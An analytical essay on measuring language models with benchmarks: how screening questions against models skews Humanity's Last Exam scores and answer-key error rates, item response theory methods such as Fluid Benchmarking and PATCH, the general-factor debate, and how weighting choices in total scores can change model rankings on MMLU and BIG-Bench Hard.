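The low scores of early 2025 are weaker evidence about the models' abilities than they seem. Suppose a model can reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions, always fails 300, and gets the other 100 right half the time. It scores 65%. A benchmark maker tries each question on the model once and discards the ones it gets right, which removes the 600 and about 50 of the 100. On a second run, the model gets about 25 of the remaining 350 right, only because its answers vary from run to run. Its score is now 7%, although the model hasn't changed.

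A score of 7% on deliberately hard questions doesn't show that the model has 7% of expert knowledge or that experts would do better. If a benchmark maker had tried the questions on a few professors and kept only the ones they failed, those professors would score close to zero. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes its results as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts, but it reports no human score on the full set. A chemist, for example, would presumably fail most of the questions on classics and linguistics.

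The consortium acknowledges that low scores are partly by design. It warns that small changes near zero "are not strongly indicative of progress". On a set of 2,500 questions, a rise from 3% to 5% is only 50 more correct answers, and could come from luck on questions that a model sometimes gets right.

HLE also records how confident models say they are, and the early results looked very poor. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%, meaning its stated confidence was usually far above its success rate. Part of this error also comes from how the questions were selected. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a benchmark maker keeps only the 200 questions it failed, the model will still state 80% confidence, but all of its answers will be wrong. Models that weren't used to screen the questions provide better evidence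 of overconfidence, and several of them also had large errors, including 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-5.

### A penalty for the screening models

Screening also lowers some models' scores more than others'. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly. A and B are closely related and both answer 5,800 of the same questions correctly, while A and C overlap on only 5,000. If the benchmark maker keeps only the 4,000 questions that A fails, B answers 200 of them correctly and C answers 1,000.

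| Model | Correct before screening | Correct among the 4,000 kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for screening | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |
| B, similar to A | 6,000 | 200 | 5% |
| C, less similar to A | 6,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

The three models are equally good on the original questions, but C now seems far better than the others. Screening with C instead would lower C to 0% and raise A to 25%.

It is hard to tell how large this penalty is in HLE because nobody knows how the models would have scored on the unscreened questions. Scores from early 2025 don't suggest a very large one. DeepSeek R1, which was not used for screening, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, while o1, which was, scored 8.0% on the full set. Screening with several companies' models also spreads the penalty among them.

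The problem is greatest when comparing a model used to screen the questions with a model of about the same strength that was not. It matters less for models released in 2026, since none of them was used in the screening, though they may still share some weaknesses with their predecessors. A fair ranking of early 2025 models would have needed questions chosen without regard to which of those models failed them.

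### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail also increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is kept as if it were hard.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer key, which makes 200 faulty questions and 9,800 sound ones. Suppose also that the models are good and miss only 10% of the sound questions. They are marked wrong on 90% of the faulty ones, because they only occasionally make the same mistake as the question writer.

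| | Before screening | Share kept | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 9,800 | 10% | 980 |
| Faulty questions | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,160 |
| Faulty share | 2% | | 15.5% |

The authors made no more mistakes than before, but the faulty share is now nearly eight times as high. In general, if e is the share of faulty questions at the start, f the fraction of faulty questions kept and s the fraction of sound questions kept, then

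faulty share after screening = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × s)

Better screening models increase the share of faulty questions in the benchmark. If they let through only 1% of the sound questions, 98 sound questions remain alongside the 180 faulty ones, and about 65% of the benchmark is faulty. Ambiguous questions and questions with a missing condition will accumulate in the same way, because a model that interprets them reasonably may still give an answer that doesn't match the key.

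Human reviewers can remove faulty questions only if they check the answers, which is difficult when a question is meant to be at the edge of what specialists know. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the benchmark, reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. They concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. After publishing the exam, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand.

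The organisers also asked students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions. After two rounds of checking and correction, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. The similarity to the 15.5% in the example is a coincidence. With a sample of 200, the estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and an expert who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong.

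Screening could explain a figure of this size even if contributors made few errors. The consortium counted about 13,000 successes in 70,000 attempts. If 3% of the attempted questions had a wrong answer key and 90% of those got past the models, they would make up about 15% of the successes. This estimate is rough because contributors could try several versions of a question and reviewers later changed the mix of questions.

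Estimates for chemistry and biology are higher. The consortium cite a 2025 report by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which estimated that about 30% of the answers in those subjects were probably wrong. In response, the consortium arranged their own review of questions on biology, chemistry and health. They found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count. They argue that one reviewer is too few, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer. They also say that some outside reviewers looked for proof of an answer when the question asked only for the most plausible option. Both objections to the 30% estimate are reasonable, but they still leave many questions in doubt.

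Wrong answer keys also limit how high a good model can score. If 15% of the keys were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%. A score of 74.2% would then mean about 87% on the correctly keyed questions, assuming the model never matched a wrong key. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by matching wrong keys, perhaps after seeing the published answers in training.

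The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one of the nine tests in the company's overall index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in Artificial Analysis' tests in October 2026. Fewer wrong answer keys would raise the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. However, the questions would still be ones selected because the models of 2024 failed them.

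### An item analysis of the exam

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a 2026 course project at Stanford University, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson used item response theory to check how well HLE separates newer models. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that have no images, and kept the 29 models that returned usable answers to at least 95% of the questions.

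All 29 models failed the same 85 of the 513 questions. If the models had guessed independently among five options, we would expect all of them to miss only about one question. This comparison is crude, because the real number of options varied from 2 to 21 and models don't guess independently. But 85 is so many that the models must often have chosen the same wrong option. Some of those options may be clever traps and others may be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong, but the scores alone can't show which are which.

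Sharma and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the remaining 428 questions. On average, 17% of the language models answered a question correctly, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is roughly what we would expect, because the screening removed questions that the earlier models had guessed well on.

Total item information measures how precisely the questions estimate ability at each level. It was highest at θ = −0.35, within the range from −1.14 to −0.26 that covers the middle 80% of the models, and was substantially lower above zero, where the strongest models were. This is disappointing for an exam meant to measure the best models, and it suggests that small differences between the leading models on these questions may be noise.

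The screening penalty may have affected the bottom of the ranking, where a version of GPT-4o got an unusually low ability estimate of about −1.8. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the estimate was unstable because the model's answers were atypically poor or inconsistent. But GPT-4o was also one of the models used to choose the questions, so a low score on questions selected because it failed them doesn't necessarily mean it is a weak model.

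The students also concluded that the exam measures a single general ability rather than separate abilities in mathematics, biology and other subjects. They attributed 99.8% of the variance that the questions share to this general ability. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because their formula has no term for the subjects and gives a high value for almost any long test. With 428 questions, it would give 98% even if each question had a weak loading of 0.3 on the general ability. Their better evidence is that a model's estimated ability in each of the four largest subjects correlated between 0.81 and 0.87 with its overall ability, although the overall estimates include the same questions, which raises the correlations.

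All these results are tentative. The students estimated two values for each of 428 questions from only 29 models, whereas test makers usually want hundreds of test takers. The students had to exclude eight models, several of them reasoning models, because some of their answers were missing. The 428 questions make up about a fifth of HLE and leave out the exact-answer questions, which are harder to guess.

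### The case for hard questions

Benchmark makers turned to harder questions because the older ones had become too easy for leading models. By 2025, these models scored above 90% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, so their scores no longer showed clearly which model was better or how much a new one had improved. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index for the same reason, while still calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation".

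Harder questions can separate strong models better because a question provides little item information about a test taker whose ability is far above its difficulty. If two models have a 99% and a 99.8% chance of answering each question in a set of 100 correctly, their expected scores are 99 and 99.8. On harder questions where their chances are 40% and 60%, their expected scores are 20 points apart. Even carefully designed questions can have a similar ceiling if they are very simple.

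Hard questions also reveal progress that wouldn't show on a benchmark where models already score near 100%. Between o1 and GPT-5, the best score on HLE rose from 8% to 25%. Researchers can also learn from the mistakes models make on hard questions. For example, the HLE consortium compared accuracy with the length of models' answers, including their written reasoning. Accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), then fell. Models may write more on the questions they find hardest, so the drop doesn't prove that more reasoning hurts accuracy.

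A critic of HLE could argue that a benchmark maker can choose difficult questions without checking whether models in 2024 got them wrong. This would avoid the penalty for the screening models and much of the build-up of wrong answer keys. But if human difficulty predicts model difficulty as poorly as it did on the medical exam, most of the questions would be easy for models, and writing them would waste experts' time. A compromise is to screen with models and then have several experts solve every surviving question without seeing the key. The extra checking adds expense, but it focuses the experts' time on the small set of questions where errors are concentrated.

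Hard questions are most useful for measuring progress. If a new model scores 55% on HLE and an older one scores 25% under the same conditions, and neither was used to screen the questions, the new model is almost certainly better at short-answer academic questions. Errors in the answer key don't change this much, because both models are graded against the same key. A gap of two or three points is weak evidence, since doubtful answers in the key and chance could easily account for it.

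The consortium also claims that a high score would show expert performance on questions with definite, checkable answers. This is plausible as long as the answer keys are right and the model hasn't seen them. It says that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own or has general intelligence, since research means choosing problems as well as solving them.

Humanity's Last Exam gives much less support to claims about what models can't do. Its questions were selected because models failed them, and low scores are partly a result of that, so they don't measure what share of expert questions a model would fail. A high score also doesn't show that a model has the basic skills that nearly all people share.

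## Can statistics computed on models replace those computed on people?

An item's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of test takers answered it, so figures computed on schoolchildren may be wrong for language models. Several research groups therefore keep the methods of psychometrics but compute the statistics from models' answers. This requires little new testing, because public leaderboards already hold the results of thousands of models. The new statistics show which items separate the models in the sample, but they may not hold for other models, and they can't show what the selected items leave out.

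### A test that adapts to the model

Fluid Benchmarking, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, gives different items to different language models, as some computerised exams do with pupils. To prepare it, the researchers fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. They left out the six language models they planned to test and close relatives of those models.

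To score a new model, they keep the item values fixed and look for the ability θ that best explains its answers. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P be the chance of success on that item at ability θ. The estimate is the θ that maximises

prior(θ) × P₁^u₁ (1 − P₁)^(1 − u₁) × P₂^u₂ (1 − P₂)^(1 − u₂) × …

Each correct answer contributes a factor of P, and each wrong answer a factor of 1 − P. The prior gives how likely each level of ability is before the model answers anything. It also keeps the estimate finite when a model gets everything right.

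A program then picks the unused item with the most information at the current estimate, gives it to the model and updates the estimate. It repeats this until the model has answered a set number of items.

If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the estimate starts at 0. It rises to about 0.5 when the model correctly answers an item with a = 2 and b = 0. Of the three remaining items, the one with a = 2 and b = 0.5 has information of 1.00, the one with a = 1 and b = 0.5 has 0.25, and the one with a = 2 and b = 3 has 0.03. The program picks the item with 1.00. If the model had answered wrongly, the estimate would have dropped to about −0.5, and an easier item would have come next.

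Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each model and used three measures of quality:

- Rank distance, their measure of validity, is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same ability.
- Variation is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training, divided by its net change. A score that rose steadily would get about 1.
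- Order correlation, their measure of saturation, shows how consistently the score rose from one saved version to the next. It is 1 if the score never fell.

| Measure | Items used | Accuracy on random items | IRT ability from random items | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
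| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Order correlation (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Replacing accuracy with an ability estimate accounts for most of the gain in validity, and choosing the items accounts for most of the gain in stability. The gain in validity is large with ten items and small with 500. On HellaSwag, one model's estimated ability kept rising during the last 30% of training, while its accuracy showed no clear rise.

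The method also avoids faulty items. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by the program. An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, a, so the program rarely picks items with low discrimination, many of which turned out to have wrong labels.

A negative discrimination computed on pupils usually points to a wrong answer key, but one computed on models could also mean that stronger models really do worse on the item. The version of the two-parameter model used here allows only positive values of the discrimination parameter a, so it can't describe such an item, and the program would hardly ever select it.

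The validity result is also narrower than the word "validity" suggests, because both benchmarks in each pair come from the same leaderboard. If neither tests a certain basic skill, a model's ranks on them can agree perfectly without measuring that skill.

### Placing models on a human scale

Statistics computed only on models can't be used to compare models with people. PATCH, a framework by Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, keeps the statistics computed on people and estimates a model's ability on the same scale. They used 88 published mathematics items from the 2011 round of TIMSS, which tested eighth-grade pupils in 56 countries and regions. Each country or region typically tested about 4,000 pupils from about 150 randomly chosen schools, so the results represent a defined population.

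Fang and colleagues gave these items to GPT-4 with vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision, using eleven slightly different versions of the instructions. They marked the answers by hand with the official scoring guide and estimated each model's ability using the item values TIMSS had published.

GPT-4 scored above the average pupil of every country, whether the researchers used percentage correct or IRT. But the IRT estimates had wider margins of error, and GPT-4's 95% interval overlapped with that of second-placed South Korea on the IRT scale but not by percentage correct. Some ranks also changed, with Gemini rising from eighth to seventh and Hungary falling from eleventh to sixteenth.

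Both models are old, but PATCH would fix a common fault by specifying which people the models are compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that claims of "human-level" performance depend on both the comparison group and the benchmark.

A model's place on the scale is only as reliable as the assumption that items have the same relative difficulty for models as for pupils. Fang and colleagues accept that this assumption is debatable and would like tests validated on both groups, but they argue that a test validated on people is better than one that nobody has validated. Few tests suit their method, which requires published items, published item values or answers, and a clear population. Among academic tests, they found that only certain years of TIMSS and of PIRLS, a reading study, met all three conditions.

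### Sixty questions instead of thousands

People also can't sit through the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag. In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), Gignac and Ilić used the results of 591 models to shorten HellaSwag, GSM8K and Winogrande (a set of sentence puzzles) to about 60 questions each. The short versions had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99, and scores on them correlated about 0.90 with scores on the full benchmarks. Tests of this length would be practical for both people and models.

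The reliabilities would be excellent in a human test, but they depend on how much the models differ in ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes model populations that range from near-random guessing to high ability. The same short test could be far less reliable among ten leading models of similar ability, just as a school test is less reliable in a selective school.

### Why do models' scores rise and fall together?

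A short test can replace a long one partly because a model that does well on some questions tends to do well on others. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental abilities. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

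Studies of other models and benchmarks have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance among 156 models to one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance in its data to one factor, although it also uses two other factors for its predictions.

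The choice and design of the tests partly explain why correlations between them are higher for models than for people. Benchmarks are usually much longer than human tests, so random error weakens their correlations less. On the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63. All 12 tests used text, which makes them more alike than the parts of a human intelligence test. Ilić and Gignac had also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the same test.

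A general factor shows that scores are correlated, but it doesn't show why. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the idea that a single capacity causes it. Psychologists also dispute whether a single capacity causes the pattern in people.

In models, differences in training computation alone could produce the pattern. Suppose two abilities are related only in that each correlates 0.8 with training computation. They will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 across models of all sizes, but not at all among models trained with the same amount of computation.

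Model size appears to explain some of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, with the steepest rise below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 among scores on 19 tasks. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts. Training computation depends on the amount of training text as well as parameter count, so it might explain more than parameter count alone.

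Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, which includes parameter count and uses rescaled scores, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But rescaling the scores without including parameter count gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor, so this comparison adds little evidence that the factor reflects size.

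Release date has a similar effect to size, because early models were worse at nearly everything. Among 19 models on five benchmarks, the largest component explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the linear trend over time.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a counterexample. On seven of its eight factors, high scores reflected specialised training rather than size, and the best models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. However, it used a form of factor analysis that tends to spread a general factor over several smaller ones, so the result doesn't rule one out.

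The cause matters because an item's discrimination measures, in effect, how closely success on it follows the general factor. If that factor is mostly size, choosing discriminating items means choosing items that larger models pass. Gignac and Ilić report that parameter count predicted scores on their short tests slightly better than scores on the long ones, and they count this in favour of the short tests. But we would also expect this result if the selection had only made the tests better measures of size. Larger models are better at many things, so such a test is still useful, but less so for choosing between two models of the same size.

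### Which models count?

TIMSS can define its population as the eighth-grade pupils of a country and draw a random sample. Nobody has a comparable list of language models to sample from. It isn't clear whether a model and the versions other developers have trained from it should count as one model or several. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and discarded 85% of them, mostly because they were too similar to others.

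*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a leaderboard. The 869 distinct models among them came from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the 1,000 correlated 0.992, so the estimates are stable for this leaderboard. But both halves contained models from the same families, so the correlation doesn't show whether the same items would be hard for a model from a new family.

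Suppose 1,000 models come from 50 families of 20, and the results of any two models in a family correlate 0.9 on an item. Together they estimate the item's pass rate about as precisely as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 55, independent models would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a correlation of 0.90 across items in one family, although calculating it from combined scores gave 0.46.

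Evidence also suggests that the choice of models matters less than one might fear. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computed item statistics for 1,000 questions from 122 models, then recomputed them leaving out one developer's models at a time. Difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable.

Changes over time are harder to handle. If models get better at everything, more of them pass each item, but its difficulty b can stay at the same point on the ability scale. The old difficulty values become inaccurate when training makes some items easier and not others. Suppose algebra items had a difficulty of 2, and developers then trained models so heavily on algebra that the same items now behave as if their difficulty were −1. An evaluator who still uses the old values will credit a new model with high ability for passing items that nearly every new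 model can pass.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) tested a related problem by using old models to choose a few benchmarks and then predicting new models' results on the rest. With every selection method, new models' results on HELM Lite, a collection of benchmarks, were harder to predict than those of randomly chosen models.

New models can also be too capable for the items to measure well. Fluid Benchmarking assigns effectively the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of its 102 original models solved, so it can't use those items properly to measure a model that is better than all 102. Hofmann and colleagues advise evaluators to refit the item values regularly. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, on a scale where top models had abilities well above 3.

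The study used only 12 models. The researchers deliberately included several weak ones, because strong models alone would have solved most items and hidden differences in discrimination. This was sensible, but the discrimination values therefore depend partly on which weak models they chose. Rankings based on the items they selected did agree better with people's preferences among models, which is some evidence that the values are useful.

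Statistics computed on models also depend on the testing conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected MMLU items with statistics from one language and used them to rank models in another. Agreement with the ranking on the full set was 0.877 when the selection used difficulty alone and 0.777 when it also used discrimination, so discrimination seems to carry over less well. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the estimated abilities of the same 22 models differed between two leaderboards, probably in large part because one recorded probabilities and the other recorded only the chosen answer.

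A single ability score may also be too simple a description of a model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a measure of distance between each model and each item, because models can differ systematically in which items they do well on, in ways that overall ability doesn't explain. Two models with the same estimated ability may therefore have quite different weaknesses.

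### The questions that every model passes

Popham's objection to school tests would apply even if the sample of models were perfect. A benchmark maker who selects items to spread out the models' scores will drop any item that every model in the sample answers correctly, however important the skill it tests.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, November 2026) tests language models on the facts about Kiswahili and English that teachers need to teach young children to read. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters *d* and *h* stand for in the Kiswahili word *fedha* (the answer is one). Language models drafted the questions from curricula, teachers' guides and pupils' books.

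Ten models of widely varying strength then answered every question. The researchers' program dropped the questions that all ten passed, favoured questions with high discrimination, and tried to balance topics and school grades. It kept the questions that no model passed so that experts could check them.

| | Kiswahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before selection | 307 | 377 |
| Questions after selection | 150 | 140 |
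| Removed, passed by all ten models | 85 | 217 |
| Removed for other reasons | 72 | 20 |

Experts later cut the sets to 135 and 137 questions. In Kiswahili, the selection had removed all the pre-primary questions and 80% of those on pragmatics and discourse, which concern how people use language in context. Both groups were already small. The ten models ranked in the same order before and after the selection.

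This doesn't rule out a loss, because removing a question that all ten models pass can't change their ranking. In English, all ten pass 217 of the 237 removed questions, so only the other 20 could have changed the ranking.

The check also covers only the ten models that Lelièvre and colleagues used to select the questions. They later tested 121 models in Kiswahili, including small ones that could run on a phone or tablet. The small models averaged 24%. Some of them may fail questions that all ten passed, and two of them could then be ranked in the wrong order, as in the earlier example with 100 items. The range of the ten models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers also repeated the selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time, and a selected question was selected again about 90% of the time. The selection therefore doesn't depend heavily on one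 or two of the models, but every run still drew on the same ten.

Removing easy questions also changes what a score means. A model that passes 90 of the 150 selected Kiswahili questions scores 60%. If the 85 questions that all ten models passed were added back, it could score up to 175 out of 235, or 74%. Someone deciding whether the model knows enough Kiswahili might reach a different conclusion from each figure. Experts suggested to the researchers that a trained teacher would score roughly 80 to 90% on the final questions, but no group of teachers has taken the test.

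### When a ranking is enough

A benchmark maker can reply that a ranking needs only the questions on which models differ. This is correct when all the models would pass the removed questions. The shorter test then saves time and money without changing which model comes first. That ranking may be enough for an engineer choosing the strongest of several large models for work like that in the benchmark.

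The reply also works well for following a model during training, which Hofmann and colleagues tested. A developer doing this mainly wants to know whether the latest version is better than the last. Fluid Benchmarking has an advantage over permanently deleting questions, because the easy questions stay in the pool and the program can still give them to a weak model.

A ranking is not enough to show whether a model is fit for a job or how it compares with people. For example, a Kenyan school that wants to use a small model on tablets has to know whether the model has the pre-primary knowledge its youngest pupils need. The 85 removed questions could serve as a separate check, with a pass mark close to 100%. Ten models have already given the expected answers to them, so the answer key is probably right, and asking 85 short questions takes little compute.

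## When can a total score be trusted to rank models?

A total score combines results on many questions, often of different kinds, into one number, so whoever computes it has to decide how much each kind counts. Two evaluators who weight the kinds differently can disagree about which of two models is better, even if they use the same answers and find no fault with any question.

### Averaging by question or by subject

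The table shows two invented models that answer MMLU's 303 chemistry and 1,763 law questions, the imbalance that Sühr and colleagues pointed out.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (303 questions) | 90% | 50% |
| Law (1,763 questions) | 60% | 70% |
| Average over questions | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| Average over subjects | 75% | 60% |

Y leads when every question counts equally, because there are almost six times as many law questions. X leads when each subject counts for half. If chemistry has a share w of the weight, X's lead in percentage points is

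40w − 10(1 − w) = 50w − 10

X therefore leads whenever chemistry counts for more than 20% of the total. Averaging over questions gives chemistry a weight of 14.7%, only because of how many questions the makers collected on each subject. Neither average is the correct one. A law firm should look at the law score, and a chemical company at the chemistry score. Fluid Benchmarking estimates an ability instead of an average, but this doesn't avoid the choice of weights, since the estimate also depends on the mix of questions.

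### Science questions and the rest of MMLU

X and Y are extreme cases, and real models may be much more even. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (September 2026), Paquin and Jain examined the responses of 1,000 models with public weights to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They divided the questions as MMLU's makers had, into 3,153 questions in 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects and 10,889 questions in 38 other subjects. STEM gets 22% of the weight in an average over questions and a third in an average over subjects.

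Paquin and Jain fitted a version of item response theory that gives each model two abilities, one for STEM and one for everything else, and found that the two correlated at 0.965 across models. As a simpler check, they correlated scores on the STEM questions with scores on equally large random samples of the other questions. The correlation was 0.977 after correction for random error.

Paquin and Jain conclude that the two parts don't measure a single interchangeable ability, because the correlation is reliably below 1. But the correlation is 0.965, which could also be used to defend the total score. It means that one ability accounts for 93% of the variance in the other, and with 14 million responses even a trivial departure from 1 is detectable. When Paquin and Jain hid 5% of the responses and predicted them, using two abilities instead of one improved the predictions, but raised the probability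 assigned to the actual result by less than 0.04% on average.

Critics have a better argument, which is about the choice of models. These 1,000 models range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and the weakest are bad at everything. People usually choose between a few good models. Write a model's STEM ability as g + d and its other ability as g − d, where g is its general level and d is how far it leans towards STEM. If g and d are unrelated,

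correlation = (variance of g − variance of d) / (variance of g + variance of d)

With both abilities scaled to a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.965 implies a variance of 0.9825 for g and 0.0175 for d. Among models of similar strength, whose general levels have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of about 1, the variance of g falls to 0.04 and the correlation falls to 0.39, although the models lean towards or away from STEM as much as before. If strong models lean as much as weak ones, as this calculation assumes, the correlation of 0.965 supports the defenders when models differ widely in strength, but gives little support for using a total score to choose between the leaders.

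Dividing subjects into STEM and non-STEM is also a poor substitute for dividing them into reasoning and recall. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, and formal logic counts as non-STEM. A high correlation between scores on the two parts therefore can't show that recall and reasoning are correlated. There is also no strong evidence for the audit's claim that the total mainly reflects factual recall. Nine features of a question's wording, including an estimate of how many steps of reasoning it requires, explained less than 4% of the variance in difficulty.

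Paquin and Jain also calculated how many models a user would wrongly select by using the total to pick the best on STEM. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best on STEM. Of the top ten by total, two were not among the ten best.

Much of this displacement would also occur with questions from other subjects. When the researchers replaced the STEM questions with an equally large random set from the whole benchmark, 14.4% of the top 50 were out of place, because a smaller set of questions gives a noisier ranking. With randomly chosen whole subjects, the figure was 22.4%, so the total is about as unreliable for choosing a STEM model as for any other group of subjects of that size. The total can still mislead a user who cares about a particular group of subjects, though the effect may be small, since a model can drop out of the top 50 by falling from 48th to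 53rd. Seven pairs of duplicate models with nearly identical totals differed by a median of 3 places on STEM, and one pair differed by 23.

For some models, the gap between STEM ability and other ability is too large to be noise. This gap had a standard deviation of 0.19, but Qwen2-72B's gap was 0.88 in favour of STEM. Anyone who picked models by total score would have underrated it for scientific work.

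### Two equal totals and 2,158 disagreements

Averages by subject can also hide differences between models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small model from the Phi family got 3,253 questions right, and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters got 3,239 right. Yet on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right, Phi on 1,086 and DeepSeek on 1,072.

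Some of the disagreement depends on the task. Phi scored 92% on the order of adjectives and 22% on geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56% on both. A user could see this in a table of task scores. But some of the disagreement depends on which answer is correct, as it did for three other models on Web of Lies, a task of 250 questions that are all answered "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" (122 questions) | Correct when the answer is "No" (128 questions) | Task score |
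|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 91.6% |

BgGPT apparently answered "Yes" to every question and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No" to every question. Hebrew-Gemma scores higher only because "No" is correct slightly more often. If six questions whose correct answer is "No" were replaced with six whose correct answer is "Yes", BgGPT would lead by the same margin.

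To look for such patterns across the whole benchmark, Luo and colleagues used this model of a correct answer:

log-odds of success = θ + β − distance

Here θ is the language model's overall level and β is how easy the question is. A program uses the results to estimate a two-dimensional map of models and questions, and the distance is how far apart the model and the question are on that map. A model lies close to the questions on which it does unusually well. Questions with the same correct answer often lay close together, so the researchers added a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer, such as "Yes" or "B", is correct.

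They then ranked the models with and without the average contribution of this term. Without it, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. Half of the models moved at least 61 places.

These results don't establish 97th as DeepSeek's true rank. When the researchers let the answer effects vary from task to task, the median change in rank fell to 22 places. Questions with the answer "Yes" may also differ in content from those with the answer "No", so part of the effect could reflect real ability. Testing models on pairs of questions that differ only in what makes one answer correct would help separate answer effects from ability.

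The scoring method also contributes. In a second experiment on 18 models, Luo and colleagues scored answers by the probability a model gave either to each option's letter or to the option's full text. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly with letter scoring. A fixed preference for a letter can't be the whole cause, because when the researchers reassigned the letters, models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in only 19%.

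Removing the estimated letter effects didn't recover the full-text ranking either. Among 17 of the models, the rank correlation between the two methods fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after the adjustment. An evaluator would do better to score answers the way people will use the model than to correct the total afterwards.

### Why rankings have been so dependable

Machine learning researchers have relied on total scores for decades, and the field has made enormous progress. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that this worked because rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even when scores don't. On this view, an accuracy of 80% means little by itself, but a method that beats another on one dataset will probably beat it on the next.

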